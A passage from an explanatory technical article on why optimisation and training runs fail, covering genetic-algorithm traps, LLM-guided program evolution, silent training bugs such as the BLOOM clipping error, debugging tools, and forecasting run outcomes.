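| Number of 1s, with a gap of five bits before the optimum | about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1 for the best string, 0 for all others | about 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Number of 0s, except that all 1s is best | about 10²⁰⁰ |

Only the fitness function differs between rows. On the trap function, the algorithm is far slower than trying every string once, which would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ evaluations. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) points out that the averages stay the same if the best string is any secret pattern instead of all 1s and the fitness function changes to match, because mutation treats all bits alike.

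A larger population doesn't remove the gap by itself. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that, for a gap of k bits, the number of evaluations standard mutation-only algorithms need grows at least as fast as nᵏ, whatever the population size. Recombination can help more. Suppose two parents each have 95 ones, but their 0s are in different positions. If the offspring takes each bit at random from one parent or the other, it must inherit the 1 at ten positions to have all 1s, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. But this works only if the parents differ, and populations tend to become uniform.

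### How a population becomes uniform

Selection removes variety even without mutation or recombination. In a common method, the tournament of two, the computer draws two candidates at random and copies the fitter one. If a fraction p of the population is copies of the best candidate, a tournament picks one of them unless both draws are other candidates. Their expected fraction in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − p)².

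With tournaments of two, the expected number of copies of the best candidate in a population of 100 roughly doubles each generation at first, and grows from one to about 99 in nine generations. Researchers call this period the takeover time. With tournaments of ten, it is only about three generations. Stronger selection speeds up the search when the best candidate is close to the optimum, but it leaves less time to explore alternatives. The best candidate can also disappear by chance, since with tournaments of two there is about a 13 per cent chance that no tournament in the first generation includes it.

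Variety also disappears where selection has no effect. Suppose a bit doesn't influence fitness, and half of a population of 50 has a 1 there. If every new candidate copies a random parent, the next generation might have 22 or 28 ones instead of 25. These chance changes, called genetic drift, accumulate until every candidate has the same value at that bit. In a population of N that starts half and half, this takes about 2N ln 2 generations on average, or 69 when N is 50. The lost value may matter later, when other bits have changed.

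An allele is a possible value at a position. Once an allele has disappeared from the population, recombination can't bring it back. For example, if the population is 1101, 0100 and 1001, every string has a 0 in the third position. Every offspring will also have a 0 there, whichever parents the computer combines and wherever it cuts them.

Only mutation can restore the missing 1. With 50 candidates and a mutation rate of one flip per thousand bits, this happens at a given position about once in 20 generations. The new 1 may disappear before it spreads, particularly if it improves fitness only in combination with other missing alleles. This condition, called premature convergence, looks much like an ordinary plateau on a graph of fitness, but the population has lost much of the variety that recombination needs.

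### Deception and the royal road

In a deceptive function, selection favours the wrong alleles even before the population becomes uniform. The function below assigns fitness to four-bit strings according to the number of 1s:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The best string is 1111. But strings that start with 0 have an average fitness of 1.5, while those that start with 1 average 1.125. The same is true of the other three positions, so selection tends to increase the number of 0s in a random population. Combinations are also misleading, since strings that start with 00 average 2 and those that start with 11 average 1.25. The population is likely to settle on 0000, which has fitness 3, unless copies of 1111 are present early and spread quickly enough.

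Whether a function is deceptive depends partly on the algorithm. A search that sometimes inverts the whole string could go from 0000 to 1111 in one step. In *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions*, He, Chen and Yao (2012) studied algorithms with one parent and compared all fitness functions that have the same best solutions. They proved that the hardest are those whose fitness falls as the search gets closer to the optimum, with closeness measured by the expected remaining time rather than the number of wrong bits. They also found that the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another.

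A genetic algorithm can do badly even on a problem designed to suit it. John Holland argued that genetic algorithms work by finding good short patterns, or building blocks, in different candidates and combining them. In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed "royal road" functions to test this idea. One of them divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block adds 8 to the fitness if all its bits are 1s, and nothing otherwise. The function is not deceptive, and recombination should be able to bring completed blocks together.

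In one experiment, a genetic algorithm with a population of 128 needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the best string. A simple hill climber, which flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change unless fitness falls, needed an average of 6,179. Each method was run 200 times.

The genetic algorithm was slow because of hitchhiking. When one candidate completed a block, its copies spread through the population, along with any 0s it had elsewhere. These 0s displaced the 1s needed to complete the remaining blocks. Mitchell and her colleagues also calculated that an idealised algorithm, which draws random strings, keeps every completed block and combines the blocks perfectly, would need about 696 evaluations, or 256 × (1 + ½ + … + ⅛). Combining building blocks was therefore a sound idea in principle, but an ordinary population lost the blocks faster than it could combine them.

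### Measures of difficulty and how they mislead

Since no quick measure can predict difficulty for every problem, engineers use rough measures that work on some. In 1995, Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest proposed fitness-distance correlation. The computer samples many strings and calculates the correlation r between each string's fitness and the number of bits in which it differs from the best string. If fitness is the number of 1s, it rises steadily as this distance falls, so r is −1. Jones and Forrest suggested that a problem is easy if r is −0.15 or lower and misleading if r is 0.15 or higher.

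Calculating the measure requires knowing the best string, so engineers can use it only on test problems or with a good solution as a stand-in. It can also be completely wrong. The 100-bit function with a gap of five bits has an r of −1 in any realistic random sample, because practically no random string has 96 or more 1s. By this measure, the function looks as easy as counting 1s, but the one-parent algorithm takes about 24 million times as long to solve it.

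The opposite error is also possible. In 1998, Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith described a ridge function in which the fitness of most strings is the number of 0s. The exceptions are strings with all their 1s before all their 0s, such as 11100000. For 100 bits, these have a fitness of 101 plus the number of 1s, so the best string is again all 1s. A random sample would almost never include one, so r is +1, the most misleading value. But the one-parent algorithm first moves towards all 0s, where the ridge begins, and then adds 1s from the left. Each of the 100 additions takes about 270 steps, so a computer could finish the search, roughly 27,000 steps, in less than a minute.

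Other measures describe the fitness landscape, in which neighbouring strings differ by one bit. To measure ruggedness, a computer flips random bits one after another and records how much the fitness changes. This also fails to reveal the gap, because such a walk almost never reaches it. The number of peaks is also a poor guide. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm* that a function with a single peak can take exponential time to optimise. This can happen when the only uphill path winds through an enormous number of strings. Jun He and colleagues cite functions that are easy despite having many peaks.

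### Remedies and their costs

Fitness sharing, one of several ways to keep the population varied, divides a candidate's fitness by the number of similar candidates, counting itself. If eight candidates share a peak of height 10, each has a fitness of 1.25, while two on a peak of height 6 each have a fitness of 3, so selection favours the less crowded peak. The engineer has to decide how similar two candidates must be to share fitness. Comparing every pair in a population of 100 takes 4,950 comparisons per generation. Sharing can also hinder refinement of the best candidate, because its improved copies reduce one another's fitness.

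An island model divides the population into groups that occasionally exchange candidates. A population of 100 loses one of two equally common alleles by drift alone in about 139 generations on average, and an island of 25 does so in about 35. But different islands can lose different alleles. A single population has a 1 in 2 chance of losing a given allele, while four separate islands have only a 1 in 16 chance of all losing it. Good candidates spread more slowly between islands, however, and frequent exchanges remove the benefit.

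More mutation restores lost alleles and helps the search cross gaps. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) shows that rates above the usual 1/n can make the one-parent algorithm much faster on functions with a gap. In the example with a five-bit gap, raising the rate from 1/100 to 5/100 cuts the average wait from 2.6 × 10¹⁰ steps to about 4.2 × 10⁸. But the higher rate also damages good candidates. When fitness is the number of 1s, correcting the last wrong bit takes about 3,200 steps instead of 270. One compromise is to choose the rate at random in each step, usually low but occasionally higher.

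Restarting with a new random seed helps if some runs avoid the trap where others get stuck. It doesn't help much with the five-bit gap, because practically every run reaches it. Restarting also discards progress, which wastes a lot of time if each evaluation requires a long simulation.

Engineers can also combine a genetic algorithm with local search, which improves each new candidate by small steps before selection. Recombination then only has to bring the search close to a good solution. On a string of 100 bits, testing the effect of flipping each bit adds 100 evaluations per candidate, and repeating the test after each improvement adds more. If the function is deceptive, local search makes the algorithm reach the wrong answer sooner.

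### Language models as mutation operators

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses evolution to improve computer programs. Flipping random characters would ruin most programs, so a large language model proposes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system gives the language model some of the better programs, prompts it for improved versions, runs them and scores the results. For mathematical problems, the evolving program is often itself a search method that looks for the desired object.

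AlphaEvolve uses old methods to counter premature convergence. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), these include islands and MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes related systems, including OpenEvolve, which is open-source and combines both methods, and ShinkaEvolve, which rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones.

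AlphaEvolve has produced many record results, but a record may come from one lucky run. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such systems report only the best of an unspecified number of runs. FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, is an exception, having reported success in 4 of 140 runs.

Xing and colleagues measured the variation by running the same search ten times on each of three geometry problems. The search used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and each run called the model 512 times. After each call, the search kept the new program only if it scored higher than the best so far. A score of 1 matched the best published result they used as a reference. The table compares a good run and a poor one for each problem.

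| Problem | Good run | Poor run |
|---|---|---|
| Pack 26 circles into a square | 0.998 by call 24 | 0.82 at call 437, then 0.98 at call 438 |
| Spread 16 points evenly in a plane | 0.960 by call 19 | 0.67 from call 8 to the end |
| Place 11 points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle | 0.951 by call 470 | 0.26 from call 46 to the end |

The differences come from the programs. In the poor run on the circle problem, the model kept adjusting programs that placed circles of equal size in rows. This approach never scored above about 0.89 in any run. At call 438, the model finally wrote a program that used a standard numerical optimiser to adjust the positions and sizes.

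In the problem with 16 points, a short formula did better than an optimiser. The formula places 5 points on an inner ring and 11 on an outer one, and it scores 0.960. Programs that used an optimiser got stuck on poor arrangements, and the six runs that ended with one of these programs scored between 0.58 and 0.95. An engineer who recommended an optimiser because of the circle problem would have made this search worse.

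The poor run on the triangle problem had a different fault. Its program used an optimiser that received the same penalty for each point outside the triangle, regardless of distance, so the penalty didn't indicate which way to move the point back. A single point outside the triangle made the whole answer invalid. In the remaining 466 calls, 465 new programs scored zero.

These runs resemble premature convergence, although each keeps only one program and so has no population that could become uniform. An early success fixes the general approach, and later changes only refine it. *PACEvolve* (2026) identifies the same problem as one of three main ways such systems fail, and returns the search to an earlier state when progress stalls.

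Xing and colleagues divided the 512 calls among ten parallel runs and gave more calls to the runs that scored well. Across eight combinations of model and problem, this raised the average score by 12.3 per cent over the strongest method that used islands. The gains were largest where runs varied most, but they are also the least certain. On the triangle problem with Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 0.87, compared with 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve, but the standard error of the higher figure was 0.17, larger than the difference.

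With another model of 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, neither OpenEvolve nor a similar system called CodeEvolve produced a valid answer to the triangle problem in any of its ten runs. The starting program and every invalid attempt scored zero, so selection could not favor one program over another. These experiments used small models, and the failure rates may be much lower with the models that companies use for their own systems.

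A stronger model may still produce less variety than its fluent code suggests. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, repeatedly rewrote a program without any selection. They kept returning to a few programs and structures, whereas random bit flips would have kept drifting through new strings. Rudolph's guarantee requires that mutation can turn any candidate into any other, so it doesn't automatically apply to language models, particularly when their settings exclude unlikely words.

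Variation between runs also makes methods hard to compare. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives the average, best and worst of three runs, which is more informative than a single record. But if a method fails in one run out of five, three runs would show no failure about half the time. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that checking whether an improvement is real becomes expensive, and proposes a method that tries more candidates at once when progress stalls. A search can also raise its score slightly by chance without making real progress, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes in its study of people working with AlphaEvolve.

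### Evolution strategies for tuning language models

Evolution can also adjust the weights of a language model. In an evolution strategy, the computer makes N copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then updates the original weights:

w ← w + (α/N)(F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + F_Nε_N)

Here εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose there is one weight and two copies. Adding 1 to the weight gives a score of 3, and subtracting 1 gives a score of 1. Multiplying each score by its noise and averaging the results gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the weight increases. The computer doesn't need to calculate a gradient through the network.

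In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to adjust all the weights of models with billions of them. They report better results than established reinforcement learning methods, more stable training, and less exploitation of flaws in the reward. Many researchers had thought the method could not work on models this large, because random noise would rarely point in a useful direction. But these models had already learned to produce sensible text, so small changes to their weights could affect their scores on a new task. If every copy scores zero, the update is also zero, and the model learns nothing.

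## Why a failed run is hard to diagnose, and the checks that help

Suppose an engineer trains a network to sort photographs into ten equally common categories, showing it each photograph only once. The loss starts at about 2.30 and is still there when the run ends. At least five different problems could produce this flat curve:

- The learning rate is far too low, so the weights hardly move.
- The program that loads the data has shuffled the labels, so each photograph comes with another photograph's answer.
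- A line of code blocks the gradient at the last layer, so no weights change.
- There was too little data, and the run ended while it was still on a plateau.
- The network cannot learn the task, perhaps because the photographs don't contain the answer.

A flat loss curve could come from shuffled labels, vanishing gradients or an unlucky random seed. Each needs a different remedy, and the curve doesn't show which one applies. Collecting more photographs, for example, won't help if the labels are shuffled. A programmer can often check ordinary software against a known correct result, but on a new task nobody knows what loss a correct training program should reach.

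### Broken networks that still improve

A flat loss curve at least shows that something is wrong. Many faults are harder to notice because the loss still falls. Gradient descent adjusts whatever weights it can, so the working parts of a network partly make up for the broken ones.

For example, suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, so both weights should be 1. Each input has an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Both weights start at 0, where the average squared error is 3.6. The engineer forgets to include w₂ in the list of weights to update, so it stays at 0. Gradient descent then moves w₁ to 1.8, because x₁ carries much of the same information as x₂, and the error falls by 90 per cent to 0.36. A correct program would have reduced the error to 0, but an engineer who didn't know that might blame the remaining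 error on noisy data.

Genetic algorithms can hide faults in the same way. If a bug makes recombination return copies of the parents, mutation and selection can still raise fitness.

A silent error is a fault that harms a training run without causing a crash or an error message. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent errors whose causes engineers had eventually found. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it. The engineer's own code caused 32 per cent of the errors, and the training framework, the shared software that most training programs build on, caused another 32 per cent. The rest came from mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other sources. An engineer who checked only their own code would have missed the causes of about two thirds of these errors.

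Some of the faults Jiang and colleagues describe are simple. In one program, several processes that loaded data had the same random seed, so they fetched identical examples. In another, the code that prepared images for a model kept only the first image whenever it received several. The collection can't show how common silent errors are, because it leaves out errors that went unnoticed or unexplained.

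Engineers can also overlook a visible symptom. Jiang and colleagues mention that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

### The BLOOM-176B error

In 2022, a team led by Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes a run of about three and a half months on 384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training. The model was too large for one GPU, so the engineers split its larger layers across groups of GPUs. Each GPU in a group also held a full copy of the small normalisation layers, which contain less than 1 per cent of the weights. These copies should stay identical, and they do as long as they all receive the same updates.

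The optimiser, the part of the program that applies the updates, was new. According to Jiang and colleagues, a bug made it clip the gradients of the normalisation layers on only the first GPU in each group. If clipping halved a gradient under plain gradient descent, the first GPU's copy of those layers' weights would move half as far as the others. In BLOOM, such differences between the copies accumulated.

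The loss curve still looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy of the normalisation layers, so the model could go on improving. The problem appeared when engineers merged the pieces into a single file with only one version of each normalisation layer. They have to do this at the end of training, and sometimes earlier if they change how the model is divided. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and found that merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000.

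The BLOOM team noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error. According to slides by Jiang and colleagues, diagnosing and fixing it took four more days. One passage in their paper gives 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem, and another gives nine additional days for merging the weights and limiting the damage. The figures may cover different parts of the repair. Hugging Face nevertheless called the training "surprisingly smooth" overall. It also reported several other problems, found before the main run, that appeared only when the engineers used 48 machines at once, so tests on a few machines could not have revealed them.

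### Learning rules from runs that work

The BLOOM error broke the simple rule that copies of the same weights must stay equal. A computer could check this rule at every step, but engineers would have to think of it first, along with thousands of others. Jiang and colleagues built a tool called TrainCheck that infers such rules, known as invariants, from training programs believed to be correct.

TrainCheck first runs these programs and records which functions they call and how their weights change. It stores a short fingerprint of each set of weights instead of the weights themselves, which is enough to tell whether two sets are equal. It then generates candidate rules from a few templates, such as that two quantities are always equal, that one function always runs before another, or that a certain function always causes a certain change. An example of the last is that the function that updates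 the weights should change them.

TrainCheck tests each proposed rule against the recordings and separates the cases that obey it from those that break it. It then looks for a condition that is true of every case that obeys the rule and of none that breaks it. If it finds no such condition, it discards the rule.

The last step was essential for catching the BLOOM error. In the recordings, the rule that weights on different GPUs are equal failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split up, with a different part on each GPU. A method that kept only rules that usually hold would have rejected this one. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers marked as not split, and kept it with that condition. A run on only two GPUs was enough to infer this condition. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, clipping first took effect in the second training step,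 and TrainCheck reported the fault in the third.

They then tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, six from their collection of 88 and 14 others. It detected 18, each within one step of the fault taking effect. Tools that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size detected two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. A tool that checks the dimensions of the data detected one. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause of ten of the 18 errors and pointed close to the cause of the other eight.

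In one example, TrainCheck's report helped explain why a model stopped learning after a user adapted the program to run on several processors. The software had replaced the original weights with a rearranged copy, but the optimiser was still updating the originals. TrainCheck raised 100 alarms; 52 were relevant and 48 were false. Many of the relevant ones showed that the update function did no arithmetic on the model's weights. Jiang and colleagues report that the false alarms were easy to dismiss. Some concerned a function that this model was never meant to use.

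TrainCheck needs suitable example programs from which to infer its rules. Only one of 15 tutorial programs for a popular training library used a mixture-of-experts design, so rules inferred from a random selection of the others would miss an error specific to that design. TrainCheck also detects only broken rules, so it would miss a poor choice such as a learning rate a hundred times too low, which breaks no rule about how the program should work.

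### Comparing a run with a trusted version

Engineers can also compare a complicated training program with a simpler one that does the same calculation. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a program running on many GPUs with a trusted version running on one. The tool gives both programs the same starting weights and data, runs them for one step, and compares their intermediate results as well as their final outputs.

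Rounding keeps the two programs from agreeing exactly, so TTrace runs the trusted version twice, the second time with inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. This shows how much rounding alone could alter each result. If the difference between the two programs is clearly larger, TTrace reports a bug. To locate the bug, TTrace can give each part of both networks the same inputs, so that an error in one part doesn't spread to later parts.

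In one case, a bug selected the wrong internal representations for some words when the first layer was divided among GPUs. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct program's by 3 per cent. TTrace needs only one step to compare a program with a trusted version. It detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used program for training language models, but it can't detect a mistake that is in both versions.

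A program that worked last week can also serve as the trusted version. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes engineers who maintain a modified copy of a shared training library and regularly import changes from the original (46 times in seven weeks). After each import, they run 50 training steps with everything fixed, including the seed and the data. The loss, gradient size and peak memory use must match the earlier results exactly. If any of them differ, the engineers search the changes for the one responsible. Exact repetition can slow training considerably, as Warden's example showed, but over 50 steps the delay is small.

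### Processors that calculate wrongly

Even a correct program can fail if a GPU sometimes gives the wrong answer without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it can look just like a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs with this fault from a large cluster used to train language models at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

Engineers usually look for faulty GPUs by running standard test calculations on them, but at ByteDance these tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. Many faults appeared only with particular data, so a GPU could pass a general stress test and still fail in training. Built-in error correction and temperature protection did not catch these faults. Some GPUs developed the fault as they aged, so testing new hardware once isn't enough.

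Zheng and colleagues instead repeat the calculation that failed, with the same training program and data. A software bug should recur on any GPU, while a hardware fault should appear only on the defective one. ByteDance used this method to deal with 40 incidents. But it works only after a visible failure, because engineers need to know which calculation to repeat.

### Checks before a run

Engineers can detect some faults in seconds, before training begins. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 blog post, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, lists checks for such faults, and many engineers still follow it. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a tool that runs 18 checks with a single command, usually in about a second. Four of them show how such checks work.

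**The starting loss.** The usual loss in classification is cross-entropy, or −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. An untrained network has not learned to tell the C categories apart, so it should give each a probability of about 1/C. The starting loss should then be close to ln C, which is 2.30 for ten categories and 6.91 for 1,000. A much higher value means that the network strongly favors some categories before any training. Gwardys found that two standard image networks, EfficientNet and MNASNet, start with a loss between two and six times ln C when set up for ten categories. He considers this a questionable default but not a bug.

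**Memorising one batch.** The engineer trains the network repeatedly on the same few examples. A large enough network should be able to memorise them even if the answers are random, as the image network in Kawaguchi and Huang's experiment did with a whole dataset. Failure therefore suggests a fault in the code or the hyperparameters. In the flat-curve example, the network would fail this test if the learning rate were far too low or the gradient were blocked. It would still pass if the labels were shuffled, the dataset were too small, or the task had no pattern to learn.

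**Changing every weight.** The tool takes one training step and checks that every group of weights has changed. This would have revealed the forgotten weight w₂. But a weight in a working network can also stay the same for a step. If the output is w₁w₂x and w₂ starts at 0, the gradient for w₁ is 0 until w₂ changes. Engineers often start some layers at zero on purpose, so torchtest2 gives only a warning when the gradient is exactly zero. If the gradient is nonzero but the weights don't change, it reports a failure.

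**Keeping examples separate.** A network's answer for one photograph normally shouldn't depend on which other photographs are in the batch. torchtest2 replaces the first example with a copy of the second and checks that the answers for all the others stay the same. (Some training methods deliberately compare the examples in a batch, and engineers using them can skip this check.)

The last check found a bug in GCViT, an image network in a popular software library. GCViT divides each photograph into windows and gives each window some information about the whole photograph. Suppose a batch contains photographs A and B, each with two windows. The code put the windows in the order A, A, B, B but supplied the information in the order A, B, A, B, so the second window of A received information about B. This changed the network's output scores, which had an average size of 0.21, by up to 0.01. According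 to Gwardys, the loss and accuracy curves could not have revealed the bug.

### How much the checks catch

To measure how many bugs torchtest2 finds, Gwardys put 17 kinds of silent bug into working models. After he finished adjusting the tool on one set of models, he tested it on 191 models from architecture families it had never been run on. A bug counted as detected only if a tool reported a failure on the broken model and none on the healthy version.

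| Method | Bugs detected | Healthy models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring the first 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| torchtest, an earlier library from 2019 | 40% | 24% |
| Memorising one batch | 22% | 0% |
| Completing one training step | 0% | 0% |

The training monitor checked for symptoms such as exploding gradients and a loss that didn't fall. Testing whether the network could memorise one batch missed most of the bugs, because the loss still fell despite them. For example, a network that ignores half of each input can often still memorise a few examples using the other half.

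The 78 per cent is a fair estimate for new architectures but not for new kinds of bug, because Gwardys chose all 17 himself and the tool has checks designed for each. He also looked at two independent collections of real problems. Of 28 that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, only three were bugs that a check of this kind could detect. Some of the others caused crashes or weren't bugs at all, and some were in the data, the hyperparameters or the way the program measured its results. Of the 18 errors published with TrainCheck, only three were detectable in this way. torchtest2 caught every detectable bug that Gwardys was able to reproduce.

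TrainCheck and torchtest2 find mostly different bugs. torchtest2 needs only a model and one batch of data, so an engineer can use it while still writing the model. TrainCheck needs a complete training program and correct examples to learn from, but it can detect faults in the software that coordinates many GPUs.

### Diagnosing a fault from its symptoms

In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) tested whether a computer could identify a fault from measurements recorded throughout training. Jahan repaired 59 programs posted on Stack Overflow, then introduced 27 kinds of fault in seven categories. This produced 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the program recorded 30 measurements, including the loss, the sizes of the weights and gradients, and the number of units that had stopped responding.

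Jahan trained a classifier on summaries of these measurements and tested it on programs it had not seen. Its first task was to tell faulty runs from healthy ones. Its accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 54 per cent with measurements from only the last epoch.

The second task was to name the category of fault, given that there was one. The table gives each category's F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier finds every fault of that kind and never gives that label to another kind, and 0 if it correctly identifies none of them.

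| Fault | Typical loss curve compared with healthy runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Higher until about epoch 13 | 0.70 |
| Hyperparameters | Higher for about seven epochs | 0.52 |
| Loss function | On a different scale | 0.52 |
| Regularisation | Nearly the same | 0.46 |
| Layers | Nearly the same | 0.38 |
| Optimiser | Nearly the same | 0.08 |
| Activation function | Still much higher after 18 epochs | 0.00 |

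Regularisation is any measure that discourages memorising, and the activation function is the simple function a unit applies to its total. The average score was 0.38, well above the 0.14 for random guessing but too low to rely on.

The last row shows that an obvious symptom doesn't necessarily identify the cause. Runs with the wrong activation function had visibly abnormal loss curves, yet the classifier never identified the fault correctly and often misclassified it as an optimiser fault. This may be partly because only 312 of the faulty runs had this fault, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

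Chance differences between runs also make diagnosis harder. Jahan ran each program 15 times and kept a fault only if it changed the average accuracy by at least half the typical spread between runs. A change of half the spread is still easy to miss in a single run. If accuracy follows a bell curve and the fault lowers it by exactly that much, a random faulty run will be worse than a random healthy one only about 64 per cent of the time.

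Jahan introduced the faults artificially and did not include transformers, so the results may not hold for real faults or for current language models. Gwardys cites a 2024 study in which only a minority of the faults in five collections met the study's conditions for realism. Jahan also did not tune the classifier, so a better one might get better results from the same measurements.

### When every check passes

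After a network has passed all these checks, a disappointing loss can still have several explanations. Suppose a fault in the data gives one photograph in five a random label from the ten categories. Only 82 per cent of the labels are then correct, and the lowest possible average loss on new examples is about 0.87. Correct labels could have the same limit if the photographs were hard enough to tell apart. In this case, an engineer could look at some of the photographs and their labels to find out which explanation is right.

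Often a failed run has no fault that is easy to find. A correct program that trains a network on the parity of a secret subset of 30 bits can pass every check in this section. The network's starting loss is close to ln 2, or 0.69, it can memorise a batch, and all its weights change. Yet in experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, accuracy on 30-bit inputs stayed at chance. The loss on new examples would stay near 0.69, as it would if a bug had shuffled the answers.

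With parity, the engineer can try strings of five bits. If the network learns those, the program probably works and the longer task is too hard. But most tasks don't have an adjustable difficulty, and a smaller test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale, as the BLOOM team found. So if the small test succeeds and the full run fails, the engineer still cannot tell whether the program has a hidden bug or the task is too hard.

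## Forecasting the outcome of a run

Even when engineers can't explain why a run fails, they would like to predict the failure before the run is complete. The hardness results rule out a quick forecasting method that works for every task, but an engineer only needs one that works for a particular kind of run. Forecasting methods differ mainly in how much training has to happen first. Some use only the settings, some use the first few epochs, and some use complete runs of smaller models.

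### Before training starts

Engineers can make a rough forecast from the hyperparameters alone, since a learning rate far above the stability limit will ruin almost any run. They can also score untrained networks by the gradients each produces on a single batch. These scores, called zero-cost proxies, help rank architectures, but they don't show whether a particular run will go wrong later. For genetic algorithms, the usual difficulty measures can be completely wrong, as they are for the function with a five-bit gap.

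*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the outcome of running a machine-learning program. One test used 300 programs written for three image tasks not included in the model's training. Most of these programs failed to run, so the results mainly show that the model can recognise code that will crash. They provide little evidence of whether it can predict how well a working program will learn.

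### The first five epochs

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, used 23,788 training runs to find out how much the beginning of a run reveals about its end. They trained three kinds of network: ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network, and a plain network with two hidden layers. Each learned to classify either the CIFAR-10 photographs or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Runs lasted at most 15 epochs. The learning rate, batch size and weight decay varied from run to run, as did the use of batch normalisation. (Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.)

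Naik and colleagues then trained a forecaster, built from many small decision trees, for each of the six combinations of network and dataset. Each forecaster predicted a run's final test accuracy from the run's hyperparameters and the measurements from its first few epochs, without comparing it with other runs in progress. The table gives results for configurations the researchers set aside before developing the forecasters. R² is 1 if every forecast is exact and about 0 if the forecasts are no better than always predicting the average.

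| Dataset and network | R² after one epoch | R² after five epochs | Gain from gradient and weight measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.030 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.012 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

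For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the five-epoch forecasts were wrong by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas always predicting the average was wrong by 26.9.

The last column comes from a separate comparison of two forecasters, neither of which used hyperparameters. One used only the loss and training accuracy, and the other also used two measurements from inside the network. The first was the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, which divides a weight's average gradient over several batches by the spread of those gradients. Gradients of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 give a ratio of 10, while 1.0, −1.0 and 0.3 give about 0.1, because they differ in sign and mostly cancel out. The second was the growth in the overall size of the weights since the start of training.

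These measurements improved the forecasts for all six combinations, but in some cases by too little to matter. The largest gain was for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where they reduced the average error by 2.6 percentage points. Adding the four hyperparameters to the ordinary curves helped more, reducing the error from about 7.5 points to 4.0.

The forecaster also predicted which runs would fail, either by diverging or by finishing below a preset accuracy (45 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10). Five epochs into the ResNet-18 runs, it missed 19 of the 289 that later failed, and about 12 of the 282 it marked as failures would have succeeded. Most of the missed failures made moderate progress at first, then levelled off just below the threshold or collapsed.

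Even a small false-alarm rate matters when failures are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 runs were going to fail and the error rates stayed the same, the forecaster would catch about 47 of them and wrongly mark about 23 good runs as failures. About a third of the runs it marked would be good. Naik and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to advise a person rather than to stop runs automatically.

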